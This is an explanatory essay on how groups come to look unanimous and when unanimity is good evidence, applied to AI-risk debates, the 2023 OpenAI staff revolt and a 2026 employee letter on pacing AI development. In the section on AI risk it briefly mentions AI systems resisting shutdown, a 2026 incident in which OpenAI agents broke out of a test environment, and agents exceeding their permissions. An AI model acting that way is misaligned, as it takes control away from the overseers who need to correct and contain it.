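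The students were among strangers and may hardly have thought about the questions before. People who have argued about AI risk for years probably have firmer opinions, but they have more to lose by disagreeing with their colleagues.

### When everyone thinks they are the only one

In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately doubt a view but wrongly think that most of the others accept it. This can happen without pressure from anyone. Asch's subjects, by contrast, heard exactly what the others said.

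The standard example comes from four studies of student drinking that Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published in 1993. Students tended to say they were less comfortable with drinking on campus than the average student. As a group they must have been wrong, because a group can't be less comfortable than its own average. Students made the same mistake about their friends. At a party, a student can see other people laughing and drinking but can't see their unease, and if she hides her own, she adds to the false impression.

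One of the studies followed students over a semester. The men's attitudes moved towards what they mistakenly thought was normal, while the women's didn't. So a false impression of agreement can become partly true. Researchers who survey a group early may find more hidden doubters than those who wait a few months.

These studies rely on what students reported about themselves. Some may have wanted to seem more sensible than their classmates, which would produce the same gap even if nobody was mistaken about the others.

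A later experiment partly addresses this objection. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) had some new students discuss how people misjudge their classmates' attitudes to drinking, while others discussed how to drink responsibly. Several months later, the first group reported drinking less than the second. This suggests that beliefs about other students were affecting behaviour, although drinking was also self-reported.

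### Hiding a view because it is costly

In preference falsification, people know what they think but say something else because they expect to suffer for being honest. The economist Timur Kuran used this idea to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In September 1977, a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fell 16 months later. Kuran (1989) recounts in *Sparks and prairie fires* that even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put down the unrest.

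Kuran distinguishes a person's private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot, from the preference they express in public. In his model, people weigh reputation and integrity when choosing what to say. Each side rewards its supporters, and can reward them more as it grows, but people find it unpleasant to say something they don't believe, and more so the further it is from their real view. They ignore their effect on the outcome, because one voice in a whole country changes almost nothing.

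Each person therefore has a point at which they will switch sides in public. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) called this point a *threshold* in his model of riots, and defined it as the share of the group a person would have to see join the riot before joining themselves. Instigators have a threshold of 0%.

To see how this can produce false unanimity, suppose ten traders each have a private score from 0 (keep the cars) to 1 (close the street). Their scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Let *x* be a trader's private score and *S* the share of traders who already support closure in public. In a simple version of Kuran's model, with reputation and integrity counting equally:

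- Publicly supporting closure is worth *S* + *x*.
- Publicly opposing it is worth (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*).

For a trader with score *x*, supporting closure is at least as good as opposing it when *S*, the share of the group that has already spoken up for closure, is at least 1 − *x*. If indifferent traders support closure, a trader with a score of 0.9 will speak up once 10% of the group has done so, and one with a score of 0.1 will wait until 90% have.

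At first, nobody supports closure, and even the two traders keenest on it will each back it only if one other person does. All ten therefore vote against it, even though five lean towards it.

Now suppose that one of the two keenest traders visits a town where closure worked, and her score rises from 0.9 to 1. That is high enough for her to speak up alone. Her support brings the total to 10%, which is enough for the other trader at 0.9 to join her. Support is then 20%, which is enough for the trader at 0.8, and so on until all ten are in favour. The vote is now ten to nil for closure even though four of the traders privately oppose it, just as five privately supported it when the vote was unanimously against.

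A change of 0.1 in one person's private score could have stopped this. If the trader at 0.8 had been at 0.7, support would have stuck at two, because the next people in line would have needed three supporters. The public vote would then have been eight to two against closure instead of ten to nil in favour.

Kuran's model explains how a group's public position can collapse without much change in what people think. But he chose the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions because they had surprised people, and nobody could measure thresholds beforehand, so the model can explain both a revolution and its absence after the fact. Researchers can test it more easily in a workplace or a profession, where they can compare what people say under their own names with what they say anonymously.

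Preference falsification often creates pluralistic ignorance, because people who hide their views mislead each other about what the group thinks. But correcting that false impression won't always end the silence. A trader may know that half her colleagues agree with her and still keep quiet because the chairman of their trade association owns her shop.

### Copying the people who went first

In an information cascade, people sensibly treat earlier choices as evidence and eventually stop acting on what they privately know, even though nobody is lying or afraid. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the example of a journal referee who learns that two other journals have already rejected a paper. Even if she likes the paper, the rejections give her reason to doubt her own judgement.

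Their basic model applies to any yes-or-no decision. Suppose closing the high street would help trade, but nobody knows this, and at first it seems equally likely to hurt. Each trader has done a private check that is right 70% of the time. They vote aloud in turn, hear the earlier votes but not the reasons for them, and care only about being right.

1. The first trader votes the way her own check points.
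2. The second trader can work out what the first one's check showed. If his own check agrees, he votes the same way. If it disagrees, the two checks cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If the first two votes agree, the third trader follows them, even if her own check points the other way. If they disagree, they cancel out, and she is in the same position as the first trader.
4. If the third trader has followed the first two regardless of her check, her vote tells the fourth trader nothing new. The fourth trader therefore follows as well, and so does everyone after him.

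There are four possible combinations for the first two checks.

| First check | Second check | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | A correct cascade |
| Right | Wrong | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | A correct cascade or none, depending on the coin |
| Wrong | Right | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | A wrong cascade or none, depending on the coin |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | A wrong cascade |

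The first two traders start a correct cascade with probability 0.49 plus half of 0.21, or 0.595, and a wrong one with probability 0.09 plus half of 0.21, or 0.195. With the remaining probability of 0.21, their votes are split and the process starts again with the next two traders. The chance that no cascade has started after ten traders is 0.21⁵, or about 0.04%. About a quarter of all cascades are wrong (0.195/0.79).

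The third trader's decision shows how little evidence can start a cascade. Suppose she has heard two yes votes on closure, but her own check suggests it wouldn't help. The first vote makes the odds 7 to 3 that closure would help. The second vote is weaker evidence because the second trader might have tossed a coin. After a first yes, a second yes has an 85% chance if closure would help and a 65% chance if it wouldn't. Her own check multiplies the odds by 3/7. Combining the three gives 7/3 × 85/65 × 3/7, or odds of about 1.3 to 1. Her yes vote is therefore sincere, because she thinks there is a 57% chance that closure would help.

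Everyone who votes after her reasons the same way, so a hundred more yes votes would add no evidence beyond the first two. If the cascade reaches the wrong answer, about 70% of the later traders would be voting against what their own checks showed.

The traders would have done better to vote secretly before anyone spoke. If eleven of them had each followed their own check, the majority would have been right 92% of the time, compared with about 75% for a cascade. The vote would probably have looked divided, too. Once the cascade has started, the third trader believes that closure will probably work, so a secret ballot would help only if it asked what her own check had shown.

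Cascades are also fragile. Suppose someone publishes the result of a new check, no more reliable than any one trader's, indicating that closure would hurt trade. The next trader whose own check also points to no will then vote no, however many people have already voted yes. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity from punishment or a wish to fit in, which gets harder to break as more people join.

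Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in 1997 by having students guess in turn which of two urns someone was drawing balls from. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where they could have. But the students couldn't explain their guesses to each other, whereas researchers usually publish their reasons. A careful reader can therefore tell whether ten papers contain ten separate pieces of evidence or one piece that nine of them repeat, but people who read only the conclusions can't.

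### When the dissenters have left

A group can become unanimous through selection, as dissenters leave, even if nobody copies others, hides a view or changes their mind. Suppose the traders' association has 20 members, of whom 12 oppose closing the street and 8 support it. Supporters don't enjoy the meetings, so each year half of those who remain let their membership lapse. Their number falls from 8 to 4, 2 and then 1, and the last one leaves in the fourth year. Opposition rises from 60% to 75%, 86%, 92% and then 100%. The local newspaper could report a growing consensus among traders, although no trader's opinion has changed.

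People can also select themselves before they join. A new shopkeeper who likes the plan hears what the association thinks and doesn't apply.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy members of a group can leave, or they can stay and complain. If leaving is easy, the people most willing to complain may go first, and those who stay lose their allies. In one version of Asch's experiment, a truthful ally left halfway through, supposedly for an appointment with the dean. Subjects made more errors after he had gone, but the increase was smaller than when an ally stayed and joined the majority. In a real group, a critic who resigns may therefore do less to silence the remaining critics than one who publicly gives in, though an experiment on judging the lengths of lines is thin evidence for this.

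A secret ballot of current members can't capture the views of people who have left. Researchers can learn more by asking former members and people who turned down an invitation to join. They can also check whether the membership has changed. If agreement grew while the membership stayed the same, selection can't have caused the increase.

### Facts that never come up

A group can also agree sincerely on something that its members would reject if they pooled what they know. Suppose four people are choosing between two plans. Plan A has eight points in its favour, but each person knows only two of them, and no two people know the same ones. Plan B has four points in its favour, and everyone knows all four. Each person prefers B by four points to two, so the group is unanimous before anyone speaks. If they shared everything they knew, they would prefer A by eight points to four.

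Psychologists call it a hidden profile when the facts that favour the best choice are spread among a group's members. Garold Stasser and William Titus tested this in 1985 with groups of students choosing among three candidates for student president. When everyone had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When his strengths were spread among the members, fewer than a quarter did. The students mostly talked about what they all already knew instead of putting the scattered facts together. In 2012, Li Lu and colleagues reviewed 65 such studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

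In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Chloe were already worried and became more worried by sharing all their arguments, but real groups leave many arguments out. A fact that everyone knows is more likely to come up because anyone can mention it, and the others will probably nod when they hear it. Someone who raises a fact that nobody else has heard may have to defend it alone.

*Groupthink* is the most famous theory of false agreement, but it has some of the weakest experimental support. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced it in 1972 to explain disasters such as the failed American invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. He argued that close-knit groups stop looking for alternatives when they are under stress, cut off from outside advice and led by someone who makes his preference clear. Members keep their doubts to themselves and take each other's silence for agreement. His theory therefore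 combines social pressure, preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance.

Janis's case studies of groupthink are vivid, but he already knew how each decision had turned out when he looked for symptoms. Experiments have not supported his theory as a whole. In 1977, Matie Flowers found that teams whose leaders encouraged discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts than teams whose leaders pushed their own view. But close-knit teams did no worse than teams of strangers, although closeness was central to the theory. A leader who announces an answer first is therefore a better reason to worry about groupthink than friendship among the group's members.

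### What each explanation predicts

In the same group, the first two speakers may start a cascade, a few people who still disagree may keep quiet, and others may resign. The table treats each of these separately and is based on a ballot that takes place after the group has appeared to agree and that people believe is secret.

| Why the group looks unanimous | What people privately think | Would a secret ballot reveal the dissent? | What would change the public answers? |
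|---|---|---|---|
| Social pressure | Some still disagree, and others now believe the majority | Partly | One other person dissenting |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Most have doubts and think others don't | Yes, unless they have already adopted the supposed norm | Learning what the others really think |
| Preference falsification | They hold a different view and know it | Yes | A lower cost of speaking, or enough others speaking first |
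| Information cascade | They believe the group is probably right, even if their own evidence says otherwise | No, unless it asks about their own evidence | A small amount of new public evidence |
| Selection | The remaining members agree | No, because the dissenters aren't there to vote | New members, or the return of old ones |
| Hidden profile | They agree, because each knows only some of the facts | No | Putting everyone's separate facts together |

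## When is unanimity good evidence, and when is it a warning?

A group of eleven traders who each vote according to their own check is more reliable than any one of them. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the general rule in 1785, and it is still the best argument for trusting a group that agrees.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to votes between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that these chances are independent, so one voter being wrong doesn't change the chance that another is. Under these assumptions, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, approaching certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time.

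Unanimity is even better evidence under these assumptions. Each yes from a voter who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds that yes is correct by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the odds start even and twelve such voters all say yes, the odds that they are right become 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1.

Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy, and voters can violate it without speaking to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems* that anything that affects all the votes violates it, including misleading evidence that everyone sees or a courtroom too hot for anyone to concentrate.

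Shared evidence also limits how reliable a group can become. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show that adding jurors corrects mistakes in reading the evidence but can't make up for misleading evidence. Suppose the evidence points to the truth 90% of the time and each juror reads it correctly 80% of the time. A single juror is right 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A very large jury will almost always read the evidence correctly, but it still can't be right more than 90% of the time.

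Dietrich and Spiekermann show that under more realistic assumptions, large groups are still more reliable than small ones, though not infallible. They also defend discussion, which makes votes more alike but can give each voter better information.

### Twenty experts, or three?

A similar problem affects experts who give numbers instead of votes. Let *r* be the average correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one expert's error tells you nothing about another's, and 1 if they all make the same error. A group of *n* experts then carries as much information as this many independent ones:

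*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Broomell and Budescu (*Why Are Experts Correlated?*) credit this result to Clemen and Winkler (*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, 1985). It follows from the variance of an average. If each expert's error has variance σ², the average of *m* independent errors has variance σ²/*m*, and the average of *n* errors with pairwise correlation *r* has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the formula.

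Twenty experts with *r* = 0.3 are therefore equivalent to 20/6.7, or about three, independent experts. If each expert's error has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 5.8 points. With twenty independent experts, it would be 2.2 points.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts are worth | 20 experts are worth | 100 experts are worth | Upper limit (1/*r*) |
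|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 provide more evidence than any number of experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3. Someone choosing a panel may therefore gain more by adding a slightly less accurate person who trained elsewhere and uses different data than by adding another excellent member of the same department.

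The formula assumes that all the experts are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated. The right value of *r* is also hard to find. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, and other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 in medicine, economics and sport. But these are correlations between forecasts, whereas *r* is the correlation between errors, which can be measured only when the right answers are known. Two perfect forecasters, for example, would always agree but never make an error. Putting 0.60 into the formula would count the thirteen staff as only 1.6 independent experts, which could be much too low.

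### The paradox of unanimity

In the formula, an extra expert never makes the group's answer less trustworthy. But *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that an extra person who agrees can make it less trustworthy if there is a small chance that something has gone wrong for everyone at once. This result is often called the paradox of unanimity.

Gunn and colleagues' main example is a police line-up, in which witnesses try to pick out a criminal from six people. In an experiment they cite, witnesses picked the culprit 52% of the time when he was there. When he wasn't, 80% still picked somebody. Gunn and colleagues assume that those picks are spread evenly across the six people, so each witness has a 13% chance of picking an innocent suspect. They also suppose that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because only the suspect matches the description. In a biased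 line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not he is guilty.

Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at 94% when three witnesses all pick the suspect. It falls to 59% with ten unanimous witnesses and to 52% with thirteen, barely above the 50% it started from.

Unanimity among witnesses can be a warning because even honest witnesses often fail to identify a culprit. At a fair line-up, each witness misses a guilty man nearly half the time, so thirteen witnesses would all pick him only about once in 5,000 times. At a biased line-up, all thirteen would pick the suspect about one time in four. Biased line-ups are rare, but they account for nearly all the cases in which thirteen witnesses all pick the same person.

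Gunn and colleagues chose the 1% and 90% figures themselves and assume that a bias affects every witness or none. They also try bias rates below 1%, though they suspect these are too optimistic. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three.

A simpler version makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose each witness answers a yes-or-no question and is right 90% of the time, but there is a 1% chance of a shared fault that makes everyone say yes. The probability that *n* witnesses all say yes is:

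- 0.99 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.01 if yes is the right answer
- 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.01 if no is the right answer

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a unanimous yes if yes is right, divided by the probability of a unanimous yes if yes is wrong. Multiplying your prior odds that yes is right by this ratio gives your odds after seeing the unanimous answer.

| Witnesses, all saying yes | Likelihood ratio if no fault is possible | Likelihood ratio with a 1% chance of a fault | Probability that yes is right, from even odds |
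|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 89% |
| 2 | 81 | 41 | 98% |
| 3 | 729 | 67 | 99% |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 36 | 97% |
| 20 | over 10¹⁹ | 13 | 93% |
| 50 | over 10⁴⁷ | 1.5 | 60% |

After three witnesses, each additional witness who agrees weakens the case, but the likelihood ratio stays above one. Agreement among twenty people is still good evidence that they are right, though not as good as agreement among three. The paradox therefore does not imply that twenty experts must be wrong because they all agree.

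The ratio stays above one because the fault is equally common whichever answer is right. If police rigged line-ups more often when the suspect was innocent, enough unanimous witnesses would be evidence of his innocence. Gunn and colleagues note that if witnesses at a faulty line-up are still slightly more likely to pick a guilty man than an innocent one, the probability of guilt falls at first but eventually rises again as more of them agree.

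The simple version gives a lone dissenter far too much weight, though. It assumes the fault makes everyone say yes, so if nineteen witnesses say yes and one says no, the fault is ruled out and the likelihood ratio rises from 13 to about 10¹⁷. Real biases influence most people without controlling all of them, so one no should be much less reassuring than that.

Gunn and colleagues apply their model to the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all 23 judges found him guilty of a capital crime. Using error rates from a study of juries and assuming a 1% chance of a biased trial, they find that guilt is almost certain with 18 guilty votes, but that its probability falls to 79% with 22 and 59% with 23. They admit that the exact numbers are unlikely to be right, partly because the judges talked to each other. The Talmud's own explanation for the rule is procedural rather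 than statistical. A sentence had to wait until the next day, in the hope that someone would find new points for the defence.

In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, the philosopher Finnur Dellsén makes a similar argument about scientists. He imagines an outsider who already knows that most of 100 experts accept a theory, and who thinks there is a 1% chance that nearly all the others simply copied the majority. The theory gets the most support when 95 experts accept it. When all 100 do, it gets about as much as when 86 do. The peak at 95 follows from Dellsén's assumption that each expert outside the first 51 has a 90% chance of accepting a true theory, since 51 plus 90% of 49 is about 95. A different assumption would move the peak.

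### Settled science and manufactured doubt

The paradox depends on honest experts sometimes disagreeing. If each of twenty experts is right 90% of the time, all twenty will be right only 12% of the time, so unanimity is a little surprising. But if the question is easy and each expert is right 99.9% of the time, all twenty will be right 98% of the time. With the same 1% chance of a fault, the likelihood ratio after twenty unanimous answers is then 98 instead of 13. Nobody should be suspicious when every doctor thinks that bacteria cause tuberculosis. For the same reason, Dellsén excludes this example and the roughly spherical shape of the Earth from his argument.

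Whether unanimity is a warning depends on how much disagreement we should expect on the question. People who dislike a conclusion will tend to say we should expect a lot.

The paradox can be misused this way, and similar misuse has happened before. Opponents of climate science have found individual scientists who disagree with the consensus and promoted them to the public. Dellsén describes this as part of the "tobacco strategy", citing *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. *Consilience, convergence, and consensus* points out that even a few vocal dissenters can make a scientific body's statement of consensus look like a power play to silence debate.

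Claims of suppressed dissent can also be impossible to disprove. Some people say that dissenters show a question is still open, and that an absence of dissenters shows someone has silenced them. Neither result can make them more confident in the majority view. But if finding a dissenter lowers your confidence in that view, failing to find one after a proper search has to raise it at least a little.

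Dellsén thinks the existence of a few climate sceptics should make the public more confident in climate science, since it suggests the other scientists weren't just copying each other. This is right when the dissenters came to their views freely. A dissenter whom an oil company recruited and paid is much weaker evidence of independent thinking, because the company would have looked for one whether or not the other scientists had thought for themselves.

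### How to tell the cases apart

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that researchers can agree for reasons unrelated to the truth, such as a common enemy or a shared bias. He proposes three conditions under which knowledge is the best explanation for their agreement. The University of Queensland's *Knowledge Based Consensus* (2015) explains them: the researchers use the same terms and standards of evidence, different kinds of evidence fit together, and the people who agree come from many backgrounds.

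The second condition is the most useful against a shared fault. A biased line-up can mislead thirteen witnesses, but it doesn't affect fingerprint evidence. In the simple version, suppose three witnesses agree at one line-up, three others agree at a second, and any faults are independent. Each line-up gives a likelihood ratio of about 67, and multiplying the two gives about 4,400. Six witnesses at the same line-up would give only 54. The lines of evidence have to be separate, so ten papers that all use the same dataset are closer to one line-up than to ten.

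Unanimity is also better evidence if members of the group had a visible way to dissent and nobody used it than if nobody could have objected. In *Minority Reports*, Dang (2023) argues that scientists should publish minority reports alongside majority ones, because a majority report can hide conflicts in the evidence. *Should We Aim for Consensus?* goes further, arguing that a lack of unanimity is no reason to doubt a group of scientists, and that demanding unanimity harms their discussions. A group that has to be unanimous has a reason to pressure its last few doubters.

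Successful predictions are the hardest test for a group to pass by conforming, because agreement doesn't change what happens. They are strong evidence only if people who reject the theory expected something else. Astronomers' agreement about eclipses is convincing because anyone can check whether an eclipse happens when predicted, and a bias that all astronomers shared would make their predictions wrong.

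### Applying the tests to AI risk

AI researchers as a whole don't agree about the risk of extinction, so the paradox of unanimity doesn't apply to them. It might apply to groups within the field, such as the staff of one lab or the regulars on one forum.

Members of these groups often read the same books, work for the same few employers and socialise together. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics research, which suggests this kind of clustering. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, staff at one foundation and members of one movement suggested the concerned participants. The sceptics weren't a random sample either. Nine of the eleven were superforecasters, and the group all assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so if that is wrong about AI, they will all be wrong in the same direction.

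Nobody knows *r* for either side, because nobody can yet measure the errors in their predictions about extinction. If *r* were 0.3, no number of safety researchers would provide more evidence than three or four independent ones, and the same would be true of sceptics.

The concerned side has more than one kind of evidence. One is a theoretical argument, older than today's chatbots, that AI systems with many different goals would resist being switched off. Another is an incident in 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment. But the two are not fully independent, because people who know the theory may be quicker to read an incident as confirming it. The case would be stronger if researchers who had never accepted the theory reached the same conclusion from the agents' logs.

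Academics can usually publish dissenting views on AI risk, but employees of AI companies may have more to lose by doing so. Outsiders can't easily tell whether employees who stay quiet agree with their colleagues.

Predictions are the most promising test. Researchers can soon check experts' forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do next year, and measure how strongly the experts' errors are correlated. This would test only part of the argument, because someone can correctly predict AI's capabilities and still be wrong about whether people will keep control of it. Forecasts of how often AI agents will exceed their permissions or resist being shut down would come closer to what the two sides disagree about.

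## Where has apparent agreement in the AI field concealed dissent?

Few large groups in the AI field have come as close to unanimity as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. On Friday the 17th, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. They wanted Altman back and the directors who still opposed his return to resign. Within days Altman had returned and most of those directors had gone.

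Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, was one of the 747 signatories, though he had voted to remove Altman three days earlier. His signature didn't reflect what he had thought of Altman the week before, and the same may be true of others.

### Why 747 people signed

At the time, people outside OpenAI suggested four main reasons why staff might have signed. They may have believed that Altman was the right leader, or thought the company would collapse without him. They may have wanted to protect their shares, since investors were about to buy some of them in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Or they may have found it hard to refuse colleagues who kept asking. This was speculation, because nobody could tell from a signature why someone had signed.

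There is less testimony from people who were there. In Matsakis and Albergotti's *OpenAI staff uneasy after Sam Altman’s return*, published about a week later, a senior employee says staff were happy to have Altman back but "still in the dark about a lot of things". Unnamed sources told the two reporters that some employees had begun looking for jobs at rivals, even after it was clear Altman would return. Some of those employees had probably signed the letter, since only 23 staff hadn't. In December 2023, employees told Business Insider that most staff had no real interest in working for Microsoft, although 747 people had threatened in writing to go there.

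Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, said on a TED podcast in May 2024 that staff had heard the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back at once, and that some were afraid he would retaliate if they opposed him and he won. Toner has an interest in this version, since it makes the revolt against her look less sincere. Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's new board, replied that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. That doesn't answer Toner's claim about why people signed, because the 95% would include anyone who signed out of fear.

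Sutskever's account came out in 2025, after he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He said he got screenshots for the memo from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who signed the staff letter too. During the revolt, the Irish Times reported that staff were increasingly pressing Sutskever to change sides. He may have decided that he had been wrong about Altman, or that he had been right but the company wouldn't survive without him. Either way, at least one signatory had recently held serious private doubts about Altman.

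Fear of collapse fits this evidence best. Microsoft had promised on Sunday to hire anyone who followed Altman, so the threat to leave was believable. Suppose an engineer thinks the board was right. Once 500 colleagues have signed, she has to expect nearly everyone to leave if the board wins. Signing is her best choice whatever she thinks of Altman, and her signature makes it easier for the next person to sign. This resembles Kuran's model of revolutions, except that she fears for the company more than for her reputation.

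Staff also had to judge without the facts that had persuaded the directors. The board had given one vague public reason, and employees generally had not read Sutskever's memo. Like a group with a hidden profile, they could agree sincerely because they had not seen the evidence for the other side. It is unclear whether that evidence would have changed many minds.

The letter is strong evidence that staff wanted OpenAI to survive, but much weaker evidence of how much they trusted Altman. None of this shows that most of them secretly opposed him. Nobody seems to have polled them anonymously, and the senior employee who complained of being in the dark was still glad to have him back.

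### Silence after leaving

Former employees could have filled in this record, but many had promised not to. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some were worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused anyway. He said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

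Altman said he was embarrassed, hadn't known about the clause on shares, and that OpenAI had never used it. Vox then published company documents that contained such clauses and carried his signature. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and Kokotajlo kept his. The company also released former employees from their promise not to criticise it, except where it had made the same promise in return.

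These terms can't explain the 2023 signatures, because they applied only to people leaving the company. But they do mean that the silence of people who left before May 2024 is poor evidence that they approved of the company. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk. Six of them withheld their names, including all four who still worked there. Those six are a tiny group, but they evidently still thought that speaking openly could harm them.

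### One sentence, many opinions

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk concealed disagreement that some signatories had already voiced in public. Sam Altman and Yoshua Bengio both signed it. Two months earlier, Bengio had signed the letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training, while Altman had criticised that letter for lacking technical detail. They could agree that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority and still disagree about whether to pause training.

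Bruce Schneier is an even clearer example. Newspapers reported the statement as a warning from experts that AI could wipe out humanity. Within days, Schneier wrote on his blog that he had signed it but didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war to mean that the risk deserved serious attention without panic. Anyone counting signatures would have included him among the experts who feared extinction.

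More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a longer statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could deliberately "pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) correctly reported that they wanted to be able to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary". But Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that they had urged the government to slow the pace of development.

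The letter's wording brought in people who would not have signed a call for a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi, who supports the letter, says three choices widened its appeal: it separates preparing to act from acting, avoids the words "pause" and "slowdown", and doesn't spell out how bad things could get. People who think the danger is remote can sign it alongside people who are terrified.

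Both kinds of people signed, and the table compares their comments. Most come from a copy of the list and its comments that akrolsmir (2026) saved on launch day under the same title, *Pacing the Frontier*. Drake Thomas's estimate comes from a later post, thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

| Question | One signatory's view | Another signatory's view |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the situation? | The current pace isn't dangerous yet (Jeremy Hadfield, Anthropic) | There is roughly a 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction, or worse (Drake Thomas, Anthropic) |
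| Will we need a slowdown? | Perhaps never (Dawn Song, Meta) | Every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future looks frightening (David Clyde, OpenAI) |
| Could pacing backfire? | Yes, it could do more harm than good (Danny Sawyer, Google) | There is nothing to lose from slowing down together (Luke Bennett, Anthropic) |
| Who should act first? | AI companies, voluntarily (John Schulman, Thinking Machines) | Regulators, with binding rules now (Francesca Surraco, Anthropic) |
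| What about other countries? | America should keep its lead (Dylan Moore, OpenAI) | Work with China, which has shown interest (Michael Thiessen, Google) |

Signatories disagree about what "pace" means. Dean Ball of OpenAI means a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thinks the world may soon need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Lauren Deason of Meta signed but commented that the phrase about pacing needs much more clarity.

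The organisers published the comments beside the signatures, so these differences were public. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* used the comments to report that the signatories disagree. But only 70 of the 1,134 people who had signed by then left a public comment, so the views of the other 94% are mostly unknown. People with strong or unusual opinions were probably more likely to comment.

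People can also cite a broad statement in support of a narrower demand than its signatories made. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the employees' letter when he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta calling for a pause in AI development. He described the employees as having asked for a pause button, which is roughly accurate, but the signatories disagree about whether development should pause now.

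Still, the letter may have revealed more agreement than it concealed. Schulman said he signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at all the companies, in both America and China, see that the others also want to slow down. Both hoped to correct pluralistic ignorance about how many people were worried. The letter could partly do this, because it showed employees that hundreds of colleagues wanted the option of slowing down, but it didn't show how many wanted to use it.

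### What about the people who didn't sign?

On the evening of the launch, Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures from three companies with their headcounts on LinkedIn. Thezvi reproduces his figures.

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
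| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

These shares are rough. Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which could also have counted mentions in the comments. Google employs far more than 10,000 people, and its signatories include staff from its cloud business, so the 1.9% divides signatures from all of Google by what looks like DeepMind's headcount.

Even an exact share of signatories wouldn't show how many employees agreed with the letter, because those who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared trouble or been on holiday. If one in ten supporters signed, a signing rate of 4.2% would mean that 42% of staff supported the letter. If one in twenty signed, 84% of staff supported it. If nearly every supporter signed, support was barely above 4%.

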